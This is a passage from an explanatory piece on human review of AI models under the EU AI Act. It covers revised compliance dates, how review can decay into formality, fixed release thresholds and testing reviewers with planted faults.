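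The Act's original timetable applied these articles to most high-risk uses from 2 August 2026, and to AI in products covered by existing safety laws from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. Because the dates in the 2024 text may no longer apply, an organisation should check the amended law for the date that applies to its system.

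### When review becomes a formality

A common objection is that any such procedure will become a formality. Reviewers are busy, most models they see are acceptable, and after a few months they may approve every model they are sent. The experiments give this worry some support, since people followed an AI they knew was faulty, and telling them they were legally responsible did not make them check more. Kupfer and colleagues, citing legal scholarship, say that oversight should involve active assessment and verification, and that passive approval is not enough.

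The procedure reduces this risk by relying less on vigilance. Suppose the insurer decides in advance not to release a model that gets fewer than 70% of relabelled claims right in any affected group. Model D, which gets 5% right, then fails whether or not the reviewer is paying attention. To release it anyway, someone would have to overrule the result openly and explain why.

A rule can also become a formality if a team that dislikes the result redraws the sample until the model passes, or defines the affected group so broadly that the model's failures disappear in the average. If D's reversed claims made up only a tenth of the "affected group", and D did as well as usual on the rest, it would score 81.5% and pass. The person who judges the data problems should therefore define the groups and have the sample drawn before anyone knows the scores.

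An organisation can also test its reviewers by occasionally submitting a model with a known fault in its data, as Kaur and colleagues did with the census records, and seeing whether the review stops it. If reviewers catch half of such faults, they have only about a 3% chance of missing five in a row (0.5⁵), so five straight misses would be good evidence that they are catching fewer than half. The approval rate is a poor substitute for this test, because reviewers who approve everything may be receiving only good models.

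Planted faults must resemble real ones, and reviewers who know that faults are being planted may become more careful only while they expect one. Stopping a model must also be possible in practice. If reviewers catch the planted faults but managers release the models anyway, better warnings and training for reviewers won't solve the problem.
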